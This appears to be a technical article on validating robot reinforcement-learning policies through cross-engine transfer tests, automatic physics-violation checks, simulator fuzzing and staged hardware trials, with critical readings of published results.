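Switching to a second engine changes the contact law, the integrator and the collision code at once, whereas parameter-level randomization usually leaves them unchanged. Teams can test a finished policy in the second engine, which engineers call sim-to-sim transfer, or train one policy in several engines. NVIDIA's *Train a Quadruped Locomotion Policy and Simulate Cloth Manipulation* claims that a policy which transfers between engines has a "much higher chance" of working on a real robot. How far that is true depends on what the two engines have in common.

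### Running a frozen policy in a second engine

The team first converts the robot model, which contains the masses, inertias, joint axes, joint limits and collision shapes. NVIDIA's *Migrating to Isaac Lab 3.0* describes a robot configuration that works with both PhysX and Newton. The configuration has separate places for settings that only one engine uses, and the team still has to choose those settings.

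Next the team matches the order of the joints. A policy receives and outputs lists of numbers without joint labels. According to NVIDIA's *Transferring Policies from Isaac Gym Preview Releases*, Isaac Gym lists joints depth-first, following one limb to its end before starting the next, while Isaac Sim, the simulator beneath Isaac Lab, lists them breadth-first, level by level. For a robot with two three-joint legs, the second number can belong to the left knee in Isaac Gym and the right hip in Isaac Sim. The team has to reorder both the inputs and the outputs. NVIDIA's *Sim-to-Sim Policy Transfer* provides a script that does this for walking tasks, using a file that lists the joint names in each engine's order.

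Units are just as easy to mix up. A joint stiffness of 60 newton-meters per radian is about 1.05 per degree, so confusing the two makes the joint about 57 times too stiff or too soft. Some policies output numbers between −1 and 1, which the code converts to angles between the joint's limits. If the limits differ between the two models, the same output produces a different angle in each.

The team also copies the controller gains, motor limits, delays and rotor inertia, and keeps the same number of commands per simulated second. It then runs the policy for many episodes in both engines without changing the policy's weights, and compares falls, tracking errors or completed tasks. Returns are comparable only if both engines use the same reward formula.

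### Failures that come from the conversion

In one case, policies seem to have failed in a second engine because of the rotor inertia setting. In *SKooP*, D'Elia, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained the four-legged Cyberdog 2 in Isaac Gym to walk on its hind legs, then ran the policies in MuJoCo. Isaac Gym had set the rotor inertia to zero by default, and they report that in MuJoCo "this causes failure".

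The zero rotor inertia in the MuJoCo model is a more likely cause of the failure than a policy that had exploited weightless rotors. None of the published MuJoCo runs failed, and in those runs the model had a rotor inertia of 0.002 or 0.005 kg·m².

D'Elia and colleagues don't explain the failure, but an unstable damper would fit. Suppose a light part has an inertia of 0.0004 kg·m² about its joint, the controller's $k_d$ is 0.5 and the time step is 0.002 seconds. If the engine calculates the damping from the old velocity, each step multiplies the joint's speed by

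$$1 - \frac{0.002\times 0.5}{0.0004} = -1.5$$

and the simulation blows up. Adding a rotor inertia of 0.005 changes the factor to about 0.81, and the joint slows down as it should.

Even with this fixed, the robot followed turning commands less accurately in MuJoCo than in Isaac Gym. Its mean squared error was 1.8 to 3.2 times as large across six test conditions. Some of that spread is noise, since two conditions that had identical settings, according to the stated defaults, produced errors in Isaac Gym that differed by 36%.

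A behavior that scores very low at first in another engine may still be useful there. *SimEX* (2026) tested robot-control tools that a coding agent developed in MuJoCo. In Isaac Sim, the tools almost never completed a barcode-scanning task at first, but they succeeded much more often after one trial and one repair. Mismatched parameters can also cause failures. In *DexForge* (2026), hand movements planned in one simulator worked more often in MuJoCo after the researchers fitted the first simulator's parameters to MuJoCo. Neither experiment involved a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

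A team can check for conversion errors before running the policy by hanging the simulated robot in the air in both engines, sending the same short movement to one joint at a time and comparing the joint angles. Nothing touches the robot, so the contact solver can't cause a large difference. The cause is probably a swapped joint, a wrong unit or a missing rotor inertia.

Testing in both directions also helps, because a conversion error that swaps joints spoils transfer both ways. If policies from engine A fail in engine B but policies from B work in A, the conversion is probably sound, and the policies from A probably depend on something that B lacks.

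### Two-way tests on a humanoid

Jia, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *UniLab*, ran two-way tests with the Unitree G1 humanoid. They used MuJoCoUni, which runs many copies of MuJoCo on ordinary processors, and MotrixSim, an engine from the company Motphys, some of whose staff co-wrote the study. For each task they trained one policy per engine and ran each policy for 100 episodes in both engines:

| Task | Trained in | Success, same engine | Success, other engine | Joint position error, same engine | Joint position error, other engine |
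|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | MotrixSim | 100% | 100% | – | – |
| Walking | MuJoCoUni | 100% | 100% | – | – |
| Dance | MotrixSim | 100% | 100% | 21.7 mm | 21.9 mm |
| Dance | MuJoCoUni | 100% | 100% | 19.7 mm | 20.4 mm |
| Shuttle run | MotrixSim | 100% | 92% | 51.5 mm | 56.8 mm |
| Shuttle run | MuJoCoUni | 97% | 91% | 51.9 mm | 53.2 mm |
| Wall flip | MotrixSim | 100% | 100% | 44.7 mm | 59.6 mm |
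| Wall flip | MuJoCoUni | 100% | 100% | 43.1 mm | 62.0 mm |

The walking policies also kept more than 99% of their return. For the shuttle run, the fall from 100% to 92% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the fall from 97% to 91% could be. An episode counted as a success if it didn't end early, so the success rate doesn't capture the growth in the wall flip's position error, which was 33% and 44%.

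The same configuration file can result in different training in the two engines, because the framework skips any randomization that an engine doesn't support and logs the omission. For example, MuJoCoUni supports randomized rotor inertia, but MotrixSim doesn't.

How well a policy transfers also depends on what it is rewarded for. *Protective Policy Transfer* (Yu, Liu and Turk, 2020) trained three simulated robots in DART and tested them in MuJoCo. Policies rewarded for moving faster kept only 14% to 39% of their return, while policies trained mainly to avoid falling kept 94% to 99%. The tests also added a delay and changed properties such as mass, so the engine wasn't the only difference. Still, the successful transfer of a policy that avoids falling is little evidence that a policy trained to run will also transfer.

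For a fourth robot, the four-legged Unitree A1, Yu and colleagues stopped rewarding speed above a fixed cap, to keep the policy from exploiting unrealistic movements.

### A grasp moved from PhysX to Newton

In *Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization*, Qiu, Harrison and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm in PhysX to pick up mugs by the handle. In PhysX, the policy succeeded in 93.2% of attempts with upright mugs and 94.2% with inverted ones. In Newton, the rates were 85.4% to 90.0% for upright mugs and 85.2% to 87.8% for inverted ones, depending on how much the researchers varied the arm's starting height. In most failures, the gripper closed without getting a stable hold on the handle.

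The Newton test covered only part of the task and used simplified collision shapes for the finger pads and the handle. Once the policy had closed the gripper and both pads touched the handle, a fixed routine steadied the grasp and lifted the mug. The results are good evidence that the policy's approach and grip timing transfer to Newton. But a policy that relied on an error in PhysX's friction to hold the mug during the lift might also have passed.

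On the real arm, the policy succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts with upright mugs and 8 of 10 with inverted ones. This is roughly what would be expected from the Newton test, although with so few trials the true rate could be much higher or lower.

### Training in three engines at once

*PolySim* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained each policy in several engines at once. Each engine runs as a separate program with its own simulated robots, and the policy learns from all of them together. A shared interface converts units and joint ranges, and matches friction, motor models, gains and time steps as closely as the engines allow.

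They trained a simulated G1 to copy 14 recorded human motions of varying difficulty. An attempt failed if the average position error of the robot's body parts ever exceeded half a meter. They kept MuJoCo out of training so they could test in it, and they didn't randomize physical parameters in this comparison.

| Trained in | Isaac Gym | Isaac Sim | Genesis | MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 100% | 32.1% | 22.9% | 50.0% |
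| Isaac Sim | 14.3% | 95.7% | 60.0% | 3.6% |
| Genesis | 4.3% | 72.1% | 100% | 12.1% |
| Isaac Sim and Genesis | 40.0% | 100% | 100% | 10.0% |

Training in Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis together raised the success rate in MuJoCo to 56.4%. Lei and colleagues emphasize the gain of 52.8 percentage points over Isaac Sim alone, but the gain over Isaac Gym alone was only 6.4 points. With 14 motions, a single motion going from constant failure to constant success would raise the rate by about 7.1 points. The gain over Isaac Gym is smaller than that and could easily be luck.

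Adding an engine didn't always help. Training on Isaac Sim and Genesis together did slightly worse in MuJoCo than training on Genesis alone, so including Isaac Gym may account for much of the three-engine result. The best argument for the mixture is that a team can't know beforehand which engine will transfer well, and one that had picked Isaac Sim alone would have ended up with 3.6%.

Different contact laws also don't easily explain the low scores. Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim both use PhysX, though in different versions, and policies transferred between them in only 14.3% and 32.1% of attempts. Transfer between Isaac Sim and Genesis, which have unrelated engines, succeeded in 60.0% and 72.1% of attempts. Settings, version changes or leftover conversion errors may therefore matter as much as the contact solver.

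The comparison with parameter randomization covers only one motion, which is too little to establish that training in several engines works better. Policies trained with randomization in Isaac Gym or Isaac Sim succeeded in 10% of MuJoCo attempts, and the three-engine policy succeeded in all of them. But a policy trained in both Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim also succeeded in only 10%.

Training in all three engines at once took 5.0 seconds per iteration, compared with 2.1 seconds for Isaac Gym alone, because the faster engines had to wait for Genesis. Training in one engine after another was not an adequate substitute, because the policies lost some of what they had learned in the earlier engines.

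Lei and colleagues also ran policies on a real G1 and report that all of them transferred successfully, but they give no success rate and don't compare them with policies trained in one engine. These policies were also trained with parameter randomization, so the result doesn't show what the extra engines contributed.

These policies had little to gain from simulator exploits because their task was to copy a motion. The earlier exploit was worth using only if it worked in more than 77% of draws, so with three equally common engines, it would have to work in all of them to benefit a policy rewarded for speed. A policy with memory could still use the exploit only in the engines where it worked, if it could recognize them.

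### What the theorem assumes

Lei and colleagues also present a proof that a mixture of engines has a smaller gap to reality than any single engine. Like Dann and colleagues, they measure the gap $G_i$ of engine $i$ by the policy whose simulated and real returns differ most. They then show that this gap has an upper bound:

$$G_i \le \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,L\,\Delta_i, \qquad \Delta_i = \sup_{s,a} W_1\big(T_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s,a),\,T_i(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)$$

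Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $L$ limits how strongly future return depends on the robot's state. $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance engine $i$'s predicted outcomes would have to move to match the real ones, so $\Delta_i$ is that engine's worst single-step error. The mixture picks engine $i$ with probability $w_i$ at each step.

The proof assumes that some mixture of engines has a smaller worst error than the best single engine. This isn't guaranteed when reality lies somewhere between the engines, which is how Lei and colleagues illustrate the assumption. Suppose a real foot slides 5 millimeters, while one engine predicts 4 and another 6. An equal mixture predicts 4 half the time and 6 the other half, so it is always off by 1 millimeter, just as each engine is. Whenever the real outcome isn't random, the mixture's error is the weighted average of the engines'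 errors.

Mixing can reduce the worst error only if the engines are at their worst in different situations. If engine A is wrong by 2 millimeters when a foot lands and exact when it skids, and engine B is the reverse, an equal mixture is wrong by 1 millimeter in both situations. But if B is wrong by 10 millimeters when the foot skids, an equal mixture is wrong by 5 there, which is worse than A's largest error of 2. Choosing A five times as often as B would reduce the worst error to about 1.7 millimeters. The proof uses the best possible weights, but a team would need measurements of the real robot to find them.

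The final step is also doubtful. The mixture can have a lower upper bound than a single engine and still have a larger gap, because the single engine's gap may be far below its own bound. Lei and colleagues assert that the best engine's gap comes arbitrarily close to its bound, but this isn't true in general. An engine that errs only on something irrelevant, like the television static in the earlier example, can have a large $\Delta_i$ and no gap.

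The theorem also doesn't match the training method exactly, because it assumes the engine changes at every step, whereas each simulated robot in the experiments stayed in one engine. The training return is then the average of the engines' separate returns. If one engine overstates a policy's return by 2 and another by 10, the average overstates it by 6, so the first engine alone would be more accurate. Under the right assumptions, the theorem gives a mixture a better worst-case guarantee, but the MuJoCo results are stronger evidence that mixing can help.

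### Errors that both engines share

No choice of weights can remove an error that every engine makes, such as an ideal motor that a team has copied from one robot model into the other. Yu and colleagues tested their A1 policies against this kind of error in DART, the same engine they had used for training, by adding a power limit to each motor and a series of low steps.

Engines may also share the assumption that bodies are rigid. Both engines in Jia and colleagues' tests treated the robot as rigid, so good transfer between them is no evidence that a policy can handle a rubber sole that squashes or a thin shank that bends. Two engines may even share a solver. Newton can run MuJoCo Warp, so testing a policy in MuJoCo and then in Newton with that solver is close to running the same test twice.

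Passing the test is stronger evidence that a policy will work when the second engine catches more bad policies. Suppose half of a team's policies would work on the robot, and 90% of those pass the test. If the second engine also rejects 90% of the policies that wouldn't work, a policy that passes has a 90% chance of working. If it rejects only half of them, the chance is 64%. If it rejects 10%, because the engines share most of their faults, the chance stays at 50% and passing gives the team no new information. NVIDIA's claim of a "much higher chance" therefore holds only when the second engine exposes many of the faults that matter.

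A team can check this by running several policies in the second engine and on the robot. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that any agreement between the engine and the robot holds only for the policies and conditions tested, and that teams have to recheck it when either changes.

### When the engines disagree

If a policy works in PhysX and fails in MuJoCo, either engine could be wrong. For example, the policy might fail because MuJoCo leaves a gap under a skidding foot. D'Elia and colleagues describe MuJoCo as the more accurate of their two simulators, but they didn't test their policies on a real robot.

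Acosta and colleagues found that the best-fitting friction coefficient differs between engines, so using the same numbers in both doesn't settle a disagreement between them, though measurements can. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026) replayed interactions in MuJoCo, MuJoCo Warp and PhysX with the same parameters and compared the results with recordings of real robots. The outcome depended on the object's parameters and on how each engine represented contact. PhysX reproduced the recorded interactions after the researchers adapted its own settings. A poor initial match may therefore be a reason to refit an engine rather than abandon it.

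Morgenstein and colleagues validated their Apollo policies in a MuJoCo model that they had fitted to the robot and checked against the hardware. The model included the closed loops of linked parts in the robot's mechanism, and its joint controllers used the same gains as the real ones. Their Isaac Lab model was deliberately unrealistic, so they had better grounds than MuJoCo's reputation for trusting it when the two models disagreed.

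## Automatic checks for physically impossible motion

A program can inspect the motion that a physics engine produces and raise an alarm when the motion breaks a physical law. The program can run throughout training and doesn't require a second robot model. Testing in a second engine does require one, and it exposes an exploit only if the two engines treat the exploit differently.

### A trajectory audit

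The audit records positions, velocities, motor torques and contact forces at every physics step. Recording them only once per command could miss an overlap that comes and goes within 0.02 seconds. The program then applies six checks:

| Check | Raises an alarm if | Data needed | Likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine state | A number is invalid, a contact buffer is full or the solver hit its iteration limit | Error flags and solver statistics | A solver that stopped very close to the answer |
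| Energy | $E_{t+T}-E_t > W_{\text{motor}}+W_{\text{ext}}+\epsilon_E$ | Masses, positions, velocities, torques, outside forces | Energy returned by a spring or a soft contact |
| Penetration | $\max_i(-\varphi_i) > \epsilon_d$ | Shapes and positions of the bodies | Soft soles, shapes that overlap at a joint |
| Friction | $\lVert f_T\rVert > \mu f_N+\epsilon_f$ | Force at each contact point, friction coefficient | Forces summed over surfaces that face different ways |
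| Motor | $\lvert\tau_j\rvert > \tau_0\,(1-\lvert\dot q_j\rvert/\dot q_0)+\epsilon_\tau$ | Torque and speed of each joint, motor data | Braking, when a motor can exceed this line |
| Momentum | $\lVert m\,\Delta v_c - h\,(m g+\sum_k f_k)\rVert > \epsilon_p$ | Velocity of the center of mass, all outside forces | Random pushes and resets that the log leaves out |

$E$ is kinetic plus potential energy, $T$ is the length of the period being checked, and $W$ is the work done by the motors and outside forces. The gap $\varphi_i$ is negative where bodies overlap. A motor produces torque $\tau_0$ at standstill and none at speed $\dot q_0$. In the last row, $m$ is the robot's total mass, $v_c$ is the velocity of its center of mass, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, and $f_k$ are the forces from its surroundings. Each $\epsilon$ is a tolerance.

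The engine check has to run first. In most programming languages, testing whether an invalid number (NaN) exceeds a tolerance returns false, so a simulation that has diverged to invalid values would pass the other five checks.

The energy check needs care with the motor work:

$$W_{\text{motor}} = \sum_t h\,\tau_t^{T}\,\frac{\dot q_t+\dot q_{t+h}}{2}$$

The formula for motor work averages the joint's speeds before and after each step. Suppose a torque of 30 newton-meters acts for 0.005 seconds on a resting joint with an inertia of 0.01 kg·m². The joint reaches 15 radians per second and gains 1.125 joules of kinetic energy. If the program used only the speed before the step, which was zero, it would calculate no motor work and raise a false alarm.

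The review period should be short. A robot that loses 100 watts to friction and damping loses 100 joules in a second, so an integration error could add nearly as much without triggering an alarm. Over 0.1 seconds, only 10 joules could go undetected. But if a short period begins when a foot is at the bottom of a bounce, the energy the floor returns looks like a gain. If the engine treats the floor as a spring, the program can avoid this by including the spring's energy in $E$. In the earlier example of a foot that landed between two steps, the extra 1.25 joules would then appear as soon as the engine detected the overlap.

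No single check covers every exploit. The energy check would catch Sims's twitching swimmers, but it would miss an ideal motor because it counts the work done by the motor's impossible torque as motor work. The motor check has to catch that exploit. The momentum check would catch Sims's jumping creatures, which rose without an external push.

A cabinet that creeps under a light push passes all six checks, and so does a skidding foot that hovers above the floor in MuJoCo. Two more checks would catch these cases. One flags a contact that slides while friction is well below its limit, and the other flags a contact force that acts across a gap. MuJoCo's contact margin allows such forces by design, so the gap check needs a tolerance that accounts for it.

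All these checks use the simulator's own numbers, so they can't detect a wrong friction coefficient.

False alarms add up over an episode. At 200 physics steps per second, a 20-second episode has 4,000 steps. If a check wrongly raises an alarm once in 10,000 steps, and these errors are independent, it flags about a third of all physically valid episodes. A team can set the tolerances by running the checks on a policy that already works on the real robot.

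The checks can also contain bugs. According to the *Extensions Changelog*, Isaac Lab's check for excessive joint torque worked backwards until version 0.45.3, released in August 2025. It reported a violation when the motor delivered exactly the requested torque, and none when the limit had reduced the torque. Teams should therefore test each check on a deliberately impossible episode.

### Four responses to an alarm

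Logging an alarm is a sensible first response to a new check because it leaves the training unchanged. The team can look at the flagged episodes and correct the tolerance before false alarms affect the policy.

Ending the episode when a check raises an alarm takes away the reward that would have followed. With 1 point per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the policy loses nearly 100 points if the alarm comes early in a long episode, but less than 10 if it comes ten steps before the end, so a late exploit may still be worthwhile. If the remaining rewards would have been negative, the policy gains by setting off the alarm. The training code also has to treat the alarm like a fall, not like a time limit. When an episode runs out of time, many programs add an estimate of the reward from later steps. If they do the same after an alarm, the policy loses almost nothing.

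A team can also discard the return, so that the episode has no effect on the next update. This removes the exploit's reward, but it biases training toward easy episodes. Suppose a robot's peg starts straight in half of the episodes and tilted in the other half, and the alarm goes off in 10% of the straight episodes and 80% of the tilted ones. Only 18% of the remaining episodes then involve tilted pegs. If the policy succeeds in 95% of the remaining straight episodes and 40% of the remaining tilted ones, its measured success rate is 85%. With equal numbers of straight and tilted episodes, the rate would be about 68%. Starting more episodes with tilted pegs would restore the balance.

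Discarding episodes with impossible motion doesn't directly discourage the exploit. For example, a policy might either push a peg gently or ram it through the wall, while a program discards every ramming episode. Training makes a behavior less likely when it scores below expectation. If gentle pushing scores worse than expected, its probability falls, so the probability of ramming must rise, even though ramming received no reward.

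Reducing the return in proportion to the size of the violation favors policies that make smaller violations. Like Constraints as Terminations, this method fails when returns are negative.

### IndustReal's policy update

*IndustReal* combined discarding and reducing in its "simulation-aware policy update". The program sampled 1,000 points on and inside the peg and calculated where they lay relative to the socket. For each point inside the socket's solid material, it measured the distance to the nearest surface. The largest of these distances, $d$, determined how the episode's return $G$ counted:

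$$G' = G\,\big(1-\tanh(d/\epsilon_d)\big)\quad\text{if } d \le 1\ \text{mm},\qquad\text{otherwise discard } G$$

The scale $\epsilon_d$ sets how quickly the weight falls. With a scale of 1 millimeter, for example, an overlap of 0.5 millimeters would leave 54% of the return, and an overlap of 1 millimeter would leave 24%. The weighting matters because the 1-millimeter limit is larger than the holes' clearance of 0.5 to 0.6 millimeters, so the limit alone would let a peg sink well into the wall.

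The researchers compared four versions of training on the peg task: no check, the limit alone, the weighting alone, and both together. They tested the policies in simulation on five random seeds with 1,000 trials each, and calculated success rates for episodes with less than 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 millimeters of overlap, and for all episodes. Training with both produced success rates of 84.9% to 87.6%. The other three versions stayed below 40%, both at the 0.5-millimeter threshold and when every success was counted.

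The update clearly helped, but the comparison is weak evidence that it closed an exploit. If the policy had exploited overlap without the check, it should have done well when every success counted, however deep the overlap, but it didn't. The update may mainly have made the task easier to learn. The five seeds also appear to be for the tests rather than separate training runs, in which case a lucky training run could explain part of the difference.

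*IndustReal* made this comparison only in simulation, and its real insertions used only policies trained with the full update. Noseworthy and colleagues later trained a version of the *IndustReal* method and ran it 45 times per task on a real arm. It succeeded in 82% of peg trials, 87% of gear trials and 36% of nut trials. Its peak force on the peg averaged 21 newtons, compared with 13 for their own method, which penalized force.

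Avoiding overlap in simulation didn't make the policy gentle when it ran on the real arm. Noseworthy and colleagues explain that *IndustReal*'s simulated controller could apply only about 3 newtons, while the real one could apply 15 or more. A robot limited to so little force is also less likely to force a peg into a wall, so a penetration check is easier to pass.

### Staying just inside the limit

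A policy can break a physical law without penalty if it stays within the check's tolerance. Suppose the energy check allows 2 joules of unexplained energy in each 0.2-second period. A policy that gains 1.9 joules every period passes every check, yet over 20 seconds it gains 190 joules, enough to lift a 50-kilogram robot by almost 40 centimeters. Training would favor this policy over one that gained nothing. A second limit on the total unexplained energy in an episode would reduce the gain.

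Reducing the reward gradually leaves no unpenalized overlap to exploit, but the reduction can still be too weak. Suppose a failed insertion returns 1 and a successful one returns 10. With a scale of 1 millimeter, a policy that succeeds through 0.5 millimeters of overlap still receives 5.4, far more than it would for failing. With a scale of 0.2 millimeters, it would receive only about 0.13, but small, harmless overlaps would also lose much of their reward.

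Once a policy has trained against a check, passing that check is weaker evidence that its motion is physically possible. A team can keep one check out of training and use it only for evaluation. For example, it could train the policy against a penetration check, then measure unexplained energy in the finished policy's motion.

### Judging motion from video

Vision-language models, which take images or video along with text, could in principle detect violations that nobody has written a formula for, but their measured error rates are high. In *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 short clips from video games, half of which showed a physics failure, such as a police car hovering above a street. The best method, which used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, classified 69.2% of the clips correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

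Violations may be much rarer in training than in that test. If 1% of episodes contain one, and the model classifies 69.2% of both good and bad episodes correctly, about 98% of its alarms would be false. Newer models may do better, but many exploits are less visible than a floating car, such as a 10% energy gain in a bounce, which would be hard to notice without measuring it.

More recent work focuses on videos produced by generative models, which have no physics engine whose numbers a program could check. Yang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *RoboProbe*, still describe direct detection by vision-language models as challenging. They ask such a model targeted questions and also compare appearance, looking for problems such as solid objects passing through each other. Their method's average scores ranked five video generators in the same order as human judges did. This makes the method useful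 for comparing generators, but it doesn't show how often the method misjudges a single video. *WorldPhy* (2026) instead trains a dedicated model to score generated robot videos on seven aspects, including penetration.

To measure a video critic's false-alarm rate on its own robot, a team needs clips of acceptable behavior as well as bad behavior. *Task Success is not Enough* (2024) tested video critics by pairing clips of undesirable robot behavior with a satisfactory one. For simulated robots, formulas are the better first check, because the simulator provides exact positions and forces. A video model is more useful for picking out strange episodes for a person to review.

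### Testing the engine before training

Engineers can also look for errors in the engine before a policy exploits them. One method is fuzzing, which means running software on many generated inputs. Xiao, Liu and Wang (2023), in *PHYFU*, fuzzed Google's Brax, NVIDIA's Warp, Taichi, and Stanford's Nimble. All four engines can calculate gradients, which describe how a small change in the starting state affects the result.

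One test of simulated motion relies on the rule that two different starting states can't lead to the same final state if the outside forces are the same and there is no friction or chaotic motion. The program simulates one starting state and a slightly changed copy, then uses the engine's gradients to try to make the two final states match. If they match while the starting states remain clearly different, the simulated motion is wrong. If they don't match, the gradients are wrong.

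The starting states have to be physically possible too. When Xiao and colleagues chose a robot arm's joint angles at random, over 70% of the states were invalid, for example with the palm inside a hard surface. The simulator, Brax, simulated these states without a warning. The researchers therefore started from a valid state and collected new ones by running the simulation forward under random forces.

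Of 80,000 inputs, 5,932 produced errors, although Xiao and colleagues classify a few hundred as possible false alarms. Many inputs can expose the same bug, and by publication the developers had traced the errors to seven bugs and fixed two. Many of the errors affected only gradients, which most reinforcement learning for robots doesn't use.

Two of the bugs could affect a trained policy. Brax modeled contacts only at the end of each time step, and a user had separately complained that this led to poor training results. Nimble applied collision impulses twice when several objects collided at once. Xiao and colleagues report that this doubled the total momentum, but doubling equal and opposite impulses would leave the total unchanged. If two balls of equal mass and speed collide head-on and should bounce back at that speed, a doubled impulse makes them separate three times as fast, with nine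 times the energy, while their total momentum stays at zero. An energy check would catch this error, which a check on total momentum would miss.

The fuzzing rule similarly misses some errors. Explicit Euler takes different starting states of a frictionless spring to different final states, so it passes, even though it adds energy at every step. The rule also excludes friction, so it can't detect creep or an incorrect friction cone. Adding the audit's energy check to the fuzzing program would catch the spring error. Xiao and colleagues considered comparing engines with each other instead, but decided against it because sound engines can give different results when they use different integrators.

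### Finding and patching exploits in rounds

Another way to find errors is to let an optimizer exploit them. Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) did this for solar panels in *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*. A language model repeatedly rewrote a program that arranged triangular panels above a roof, and an optics simulator scored each arrangement by the energy it collected in a day. A coding agent and a human expert then checked the results for violations of physics. The agent patched the scoring or the simulator, and the search started again.

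The first search found structures about four times as productive as a flat panel, but some of their panels floated in mid-air. The fix was to trace the connections between neighboring panels, starting from those that touched the ground, and penalize any structure with panels that the trace did not reach. The next search produced slivers less than a millimeter wide and stacks of overlapping panels. The simulator's ray tracing failed to register these as solid, so light passed through and several panels collected the same sunlight. Penalizing overlap stopped this, and limiting the structure's position stopped designs from moving outside the permitted space to avoid shadows.

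After the patches, the best design collected 2.3 times as much energy as a flat panel. It beat a human-designed open cube with the same panel area by 2.9%. Most of the apparent improvement over the cube had come from the exploits.

Before the search, the coding agent had found several small errors in the published optics code, which the researchers corrected. The ray-tracing problem went unnoticed until the search exploited it. The same procedure would suit a robotics team, though each round would require retraining a policy. Keeping the policies that exploited earlier errors and rerunning them after every patch would help the team catch any error that a later change brings back.

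Brenner and colleagues say reward hacking was eliminated, but they report only simulated yields for the final designs. Those yields could still reflect an exploit that neither the agent nor the expert recognized.

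## Trials on the real robot

On the real robot, a simulator error can't help the policy. Speed gained from a contact bug disappears, and the motors can't exceed their actual torque limits. A hardware trial can expose an exploit that every automatic check missed, including one nobody thought of.

Trials on the real robot still leave many conditions untested. A robot that crosses a laboratory floor ten times may slip on wet tiles. The robot also changes as its joints wear and its battery ages, and Aljalbout and colleagues warn that simulators rarely include such effects. A faulty reward, like the one that produced Sims's toppling towers, remains faulty on hardware.

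A trial can fail because of an exploit, an ordinary modeling error or a loose plug. To find the cause, the team has to compare the recording of the trial with the simulated run, and can then use the recording to refit the simulator.

### The Open Ant's jittering feet

Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Ant*, describe a small four-legged robot modeled on the Ant, a simulated creature that researchers often use to test learning algorithms. The robot weighs 1.2 kilograms and has eight motors and 3D-printed legs. An overhead camera tracks its position $p_t$, and the reward at each step is the distance it has moved in the desired direction $u_t$:

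$$r_t = (p_t - p_{t-1})^{T} u_t$$

In early experiments with a MuJoCo model of the robot, policies learned to switch the motor commands between extremes, which made the feet jitter rapidly. The jitter moved the simulated robot forward fast enough to earn a high reward, even though trembling on the spot should earn nothing overall because movements back and forth cancel. The physical robot could not reproduce this.

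The team then tested the simulator without a policy by sending high-frequency commands to the simulated motors. They adjusted `solref` and `solimp`, which control contact softness and damping, until these commands no longer made the robot slide across the floor. They also gave the motors a time constant of 0.12 seconds to reduce jerky motion. If this works as a simple lag, a motor whose command reverses every 0.12 seconds reaches about 46% of the commanded swing. The researchers give no scores for the early policies and didn't test the two changes separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

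With the revised simulator, the researchers trained thousands of policies (the paper gives both 2,304 and 6,912) and ran about ten of them on the robot for 10 minutes each. All walked in the right direction to some extent, but the policy that was fastest in simulation, at 23 centimeters per second, ranked sixth on the robot. Luck may explain part of this, since each policy ran only once. Simulation optimization bias is another likely reason, given the thousands of candidates.

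Lupu and colleagues also trained policies directly on the robot, so there was no simulator to exploit. With each of two algorithms, the robot learned to walk in about an hour. One algorithm normally starts with 5,000 random actions, but the researchers cut this to 2,000 (about four minutes), partly to protect the robot.

Repeated impacts still wore holes in the robot's feet. A hip cover fractured, and the leg housings and outer shell cracked. One leg broke during a training run, possibly because a screw was missing, and took 10 minutes to repair. Vibration interrupted the power at a connector, which caused brief communication failures. The feet also ground fine dust from the wooden floor, which changed the friction, so a policy tested on the first day would have run under different conditions a few weeks later.

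### A trial in stages

A humanoid is much harder to repair than a printed leg. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) point out in *No Free Checker*, a survey of ways to judge robot policies, that a single wrong action can damage the hardware, so the judgment often has to be made before the task is finished. Testing in stages limits the harm an exploit can do before somebody notices it.

| Stage | What the team does | What it can expose | When to stop |
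|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended replay | Hangs up the robot and plays back joint commands recorded in simulation | Swapped joints, slow or weak motors, commands that reverse too fast | A joint moves the wrong way or strays too far from its simulated angle |
| Limited torque | Lowers the robot to the floor on a slack safety line and caps the motor torque | Trembling, violent corrections, slipping feet | A joint oscillates or stays at the cap |
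| Low speed | Restores the torque and commands a fraction of full speed | Balance that depends on false contact forces | The robot falls, overheats or leaves its path |
| Full task | Runs the complete task at full speed | Exploits that appear only at full effort | Any limit set before the trial |

The policy isn't in control during the replay, so it can't react badly to unfamiliar sensor readings. The real robot's legs carry no weight in the air, so the team should compare its joint angles with those of a simulated robot that is also suspended. The Open Ant's jitter would probably have shown up in this test as feet that lagged far behind their commands, but an exploit that depends on contact with the floor wouldn't show up.

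The torque cap has to leave the robot strong enough to stand. Lupu and colleagues calculated that a knee needs about 0.66 newton-meters to hold the Open Ant on two legs, and they list the motor's maximum as 4.1. A cap of 2 newton-meters would leave extra torque for walking, but with a cap of 0.5 the robot would sag however good the policy was.

Passing a trial at low speed is weak evidence that a policy will work at full speed. The friction coefficient needed in a bend grows with the square of the speed, so the bend that required 0.92 at 3 meters per second requires only 0.23 at 1.5. A policy that relies on unrealistic grip could therefore pass the slow test and crash in the fast one, so the team should raise the speed in small steps.

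Experimenters need to fix the stopping rules for the full task in advance, or they will tend to let a promising policy run a little longer. In their navigation tests, Kadian and colleagues ended each episode after 200 actions or 40 collisions, and a person monitored the robot. If the person takes control to prevent a crash, the run should count as a failure. Otherwise, a policy that completes 16 of 20 runs and needs rescuing in the other 4 could appear to have a perfect record.

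### Policies that slid along walls

Hardware trials can also show how far to trust a simulator's scores for other policies. Kadian and colleagues ran their nine navigation policies 405 times in total on the real robot, which took about 40 hours, and another 405 times in simulation. Nearly all the policies had success rates close to 100% in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely.

The wall-sliding exploit described earlier was part of the cause. It failed on the real robot because the bumper made the robot stop on contact. The simulator also measured each move as a straight line from start to finish, even if that line passed through the wall. A policy could therefore get credit for a route shorter than any the robot could take.

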